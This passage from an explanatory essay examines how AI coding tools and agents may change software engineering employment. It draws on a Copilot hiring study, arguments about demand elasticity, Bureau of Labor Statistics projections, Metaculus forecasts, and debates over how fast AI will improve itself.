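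A year after their reviews, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The reviews led only about a fifth of firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those firms must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that those firms hired 29% fewer technical workers, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55. Copilot is more likely to be the cause because reviews held before it existed had no effect on technical hiring, and the later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals.

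The firms didn't lay off more people, and their technical headcount didn't measurably change in the first year. But 16 fewer hires a quarter is 64 fewer a year, or about 6% of the average firm's technical staff of roughly 1,000. If the gap lasted and people kept leaving at the same rate, the staff would eventually shrink. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones stayed about the same.

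If cheaper software had led these firms to take on enough new projects, they would have hired more engineers, not fewer. But the drop in their hiring doesn't mean that the world will need fewer engineers. Smaller employers may have hired some of the people these firms turned away, and the data end in June 2025, before agents were common. On the other hand, if the firms that bought Copilot took business from competitors, engineering jobs could be hit harder across the whole economy than at these firms.

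New jobs may also take longer to appear than job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models an economy in which AI simultaneously makes existing work cheaper and new projects easier to start. Companies can save labour on existing work immediately, but somebody has to develop the new projects before they become active businesses. A fall in hiring during the first year or two is therefore weak evidence about hiring over the next ten.

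### Can AI take over deciding and checking?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineering as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. They argue that AI has already compressed the middle layer, so even instant, perfect coding would change the job only a little more. They also argue that better models won't remove the outer layers.

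They accept that companies will let AI make more decisions as it improves. But once every company can do that, those decisions no longer give anyone an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. If every supplier's agent can choose a sensible time for appointment reminders, the clinic's supplier will have to compete on harder decisions, such as whether to offer video appointments.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that delivery will still need engineers, more because of accountability than because of AI's weaknesses. Even if agents could safely work alone, liability law, regulation and professional norms could still require a person to answer for the result. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

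This is a good argument that some people will stay in charge, but it doesn't establish how many. One engineer might be responsible for work that used to occupy ten teams, just as one crane operator can lift what would otherwise take dozens of labourers. The number of jobs would still depend on how fast demand grew.

Their main evidence for the sandwich is Demirer and colleagues' finding that the amount of code increases far more than the number of releases. This shows where human effort limits output now, but not whether it always will.

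Laurie Voss, who works on evaluating AI systems, expects agents to take over nearly the whole software development process. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Voss, 2026) predicts that they will soon review and maintain code, and later release programs and keep them running as the number of users grows. Agents are still mediocre at these tasks, but Voss sees no structural reason they can't learn them. On the main test of fixing real bugs, the best models improved from about 50% to 95% in two years, though they score only about 59% on harder tests.

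Voss thinks three tasks may remain: deciding what to build, deciding what counts as good, and making software delightful to use. Voss is least sure about the last. Voss calls the people who would do this work "product engineers" and expects there to be plenty of them, because he or she assumes that demand for software has no practical limit over the next ten years. Dentists, schools and government offices have bad websites because better ones cost too much, and many small businesses still rely on a spreadsheet and a group chat.

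Voss admits that this is a very big assumption. A dentist with a full waiting room may not want a better website even at a tenth of the price. And if an agent can build one for a few dollars, the dentist's receptionist might ask the agent for it instead of hiring a product engineer.

Others expect people to be even less involved. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, thinks reading every line of code is increasingly a waste of a person's time. Paxton would have agents review the code and a person read their report to check that the change was worth making. Paxton also expects AI to write more of the design documents, but still sees a role for people in choosing which problems to solve.

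### When elastic demand stops protecting jobs

Optimists often invoke the Jevons paradox, the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj objects that applying this to jobs assumes the same people still do the work. Mines still needed miners when coal became cheaper to extract, but if AI removes the need for a specialist, people can buy far more software without employing more specialists.

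To see how this happens, suppose a supplier sells 100 systems a year at $100,000 each, and each system takes 1,000 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour. In the second column of the table, AI costs next to nothing and makes engineers ten times as productive. In the third, AI does nearly everything, including most of the deciding and checking, but uses $9,000 worth of computing per system. In both cases, the price falls tenfold and ε is 1.5.

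| | Before AI | AI speeds engineers up | AI does nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' hours per system | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of engineers | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of AI | None | Almost none | $9,000 |
| Price of a system | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Systems sold per year | 100 | 3,162 | 3,162 |
| Total hours of engineers' work | 100,000 | 316,200 | 31,620 |

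Customers buy about 32 times as many systems in both cases. If AI only speeds engineers up, the supplier needs more than three times as many engineers. If AI does nearly everything, the supplier needs 68% fewer, because the human work in each system falls a hundredfold while the price falls only tenfold. Keeping all the jobs in the second case would require an elasticity (ε) of 2 instead of 1.5, and no elasticity would be high enough if a system needed no human work at all.

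*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for cheaper work to create jobs. Customers have to buy much more of it, and technology has to be a poor substitute for people. Narayanan and Kapoor believe software meets both conditions. Bessen also accepts that jobs could fall if software no longer needed human labour, but he expects that, for the near future, people will keep designing products and verifying that they work.

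*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people. When the elasticity of demand (ε) was 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula would predict more jobs. When ε was 4 or more, unemployment rose by less than one point. AI did about a third of the work in both cases, but when demand was very elastic, firms grew enough to give AI new positions instead of existing workers' jobs. The simulated firms aren't software companies, so these thresholds don't apply directly to programmers, but they suggest that once AI can fill whole jobs, demand may have to be far more elastic than the simple formula implies to protect employment.

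### Official projections and forecasts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US software developers will grow 10%, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, compared with 3.5% growth for all jobs. The bureau expects more demand for AI products, connected devices such as electric vehicles, and security software. Its previous projection was for 16% growth, to 1,961,400 by 2034, according to O*NET's *National Employment Trends*. The new projection for 2035 is about 69,000 developers lower than the previous one for 2034.

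The projection assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, so the bureau warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster.

Most job openings for software developers and testers don't depend on growth. The bureau projects about 106,100 openings a year for the two occupations together, but only about 18,500 of these are additional jobs. Nearly all the others replace people who retire or change occupation, so there would be many openings even with no growth, unless companies decided not to replace the people who left.

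Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expect a decline. The table shows their combined forecasts as of 5 December 2026, from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026). They give the outcome a 50% chance of falling within the range in the last column.

| Year | Median change in US software developers since 2025 | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −1.4% | −6.5% to +2.5% |
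| 2030 | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% |
| 2035 | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |

The median forecast for 2035 is the largest fall for any occupation in the forecasts, but it is far from a collapse, and the forecasters see more than a one-in-four chance of growth. If we apply their median to the bureau's figure for 2025, the two forecasts for 2035 differ by about 350,000 jobs. Although the forecasters expect fewer developers, they expect developers' median hourly wage to be 9.7% higher in 2035 than in 2025, compared with 3% for all employees. The 2035 employment forecast summarizes the informed opinions of only 61 people.

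The forecasters disagree about how quickly any losses would come. Metaculus quotes Nathan Metzger, who thinks software developers have virtually no chance of legal protection. If he is right, the law may do less to keep people in charge than Narayanan and Kapoor hope. Patrick Molgaard, quoted in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, points out that jobs for photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their main task was already practically obsolete.

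Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything vary much more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

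AI's success in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI does best, because researchers can test whether a new training method works without needing a new theory. AI could therefore speed up its own development and then overcome its remaining weaknesses. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and calls it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work.

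Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a discussion published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion above 50% (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power, which nobody has been able to test.

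Software engineering as a whole is harder to check than mathematics. A computer can verify a proof, but not whether a clinic's patients would prefer an email to a text message. Patel's forecast could still be right, because it relies on future AI learning to make such judgements. Software engineers would then have the same problem as everyone else, and the demand for software would hardly matter. If Erdil's median is right, somebody who starts work in 2026 has about 14 years before full automation, which is long enough for the job to change several times.

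### What engineers might do instead

Companies have already begun to hire differently. At the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study that adopted Copilot because of a review, the share of junior technical hires going into coding-heavy roles fell from 72% to an estimated 52%. People hired into experienced software engineering jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. The firms shifted towards jobs that combine some coding with broader responsibility for design.

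One likely task for engineers is specifying exactly what a program should do. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) predicts that AI will turn documents and bug reports into precise specifications that a computer can check the code against. Engineers would judge whether a specification matches what people want. For example, AI might prove that the clinic's program always sends a reminder 24 hours before an appointment, but the proof wouldn't show that the clinic didn't want reminders sent for cancelled appointments.

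Engineers might also spend more time designing the process that produces software. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) describes a "software engine", a group of agents that would turn a customer's requirements into a finished system. People would decide how the agents gather requirements, test their work and ask for approval. If the engine kept producing programs that sent reminders at three in the morning, an engineer would add a time zone check to every future project instead of repairing one program. This work could be highly skilled, but it might not employ many people because a single engine could serve many customers.

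Jobs are also starting to overlap more. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one participant said that "everyone is basically a full-stack engineer", meaning someone who works on both the parts users see and the systems behind them. Product managers, who decide what a product should offer, had begun building working demonstrations before writing requirements. These participants build coding agents for a living, so their workplaces have probably changed sooner than most.

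People in other professions might do much of this work. A clinic manager knows more about appointments than most engineers do, and an agent could write the code. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise, because they think the hard part is making good decisions and taking responsibility for them, not learning a programming language. They cite SWE-chat, a dataset of open-source developers' logged work with agents. In it, commits that AI wrote without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of commits written only by humans. The developers volunteered their logs and may not be typical, but the result is a good reason not to let an unsupervised agent write software that handles medical records.

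But a clinic manager could safely build a staff rota that way, and many small programs are no riskier. Official statistics would still count that person as a manager. The number of software engineers could therefore fall even as people spend far more time getting computers to do new things.
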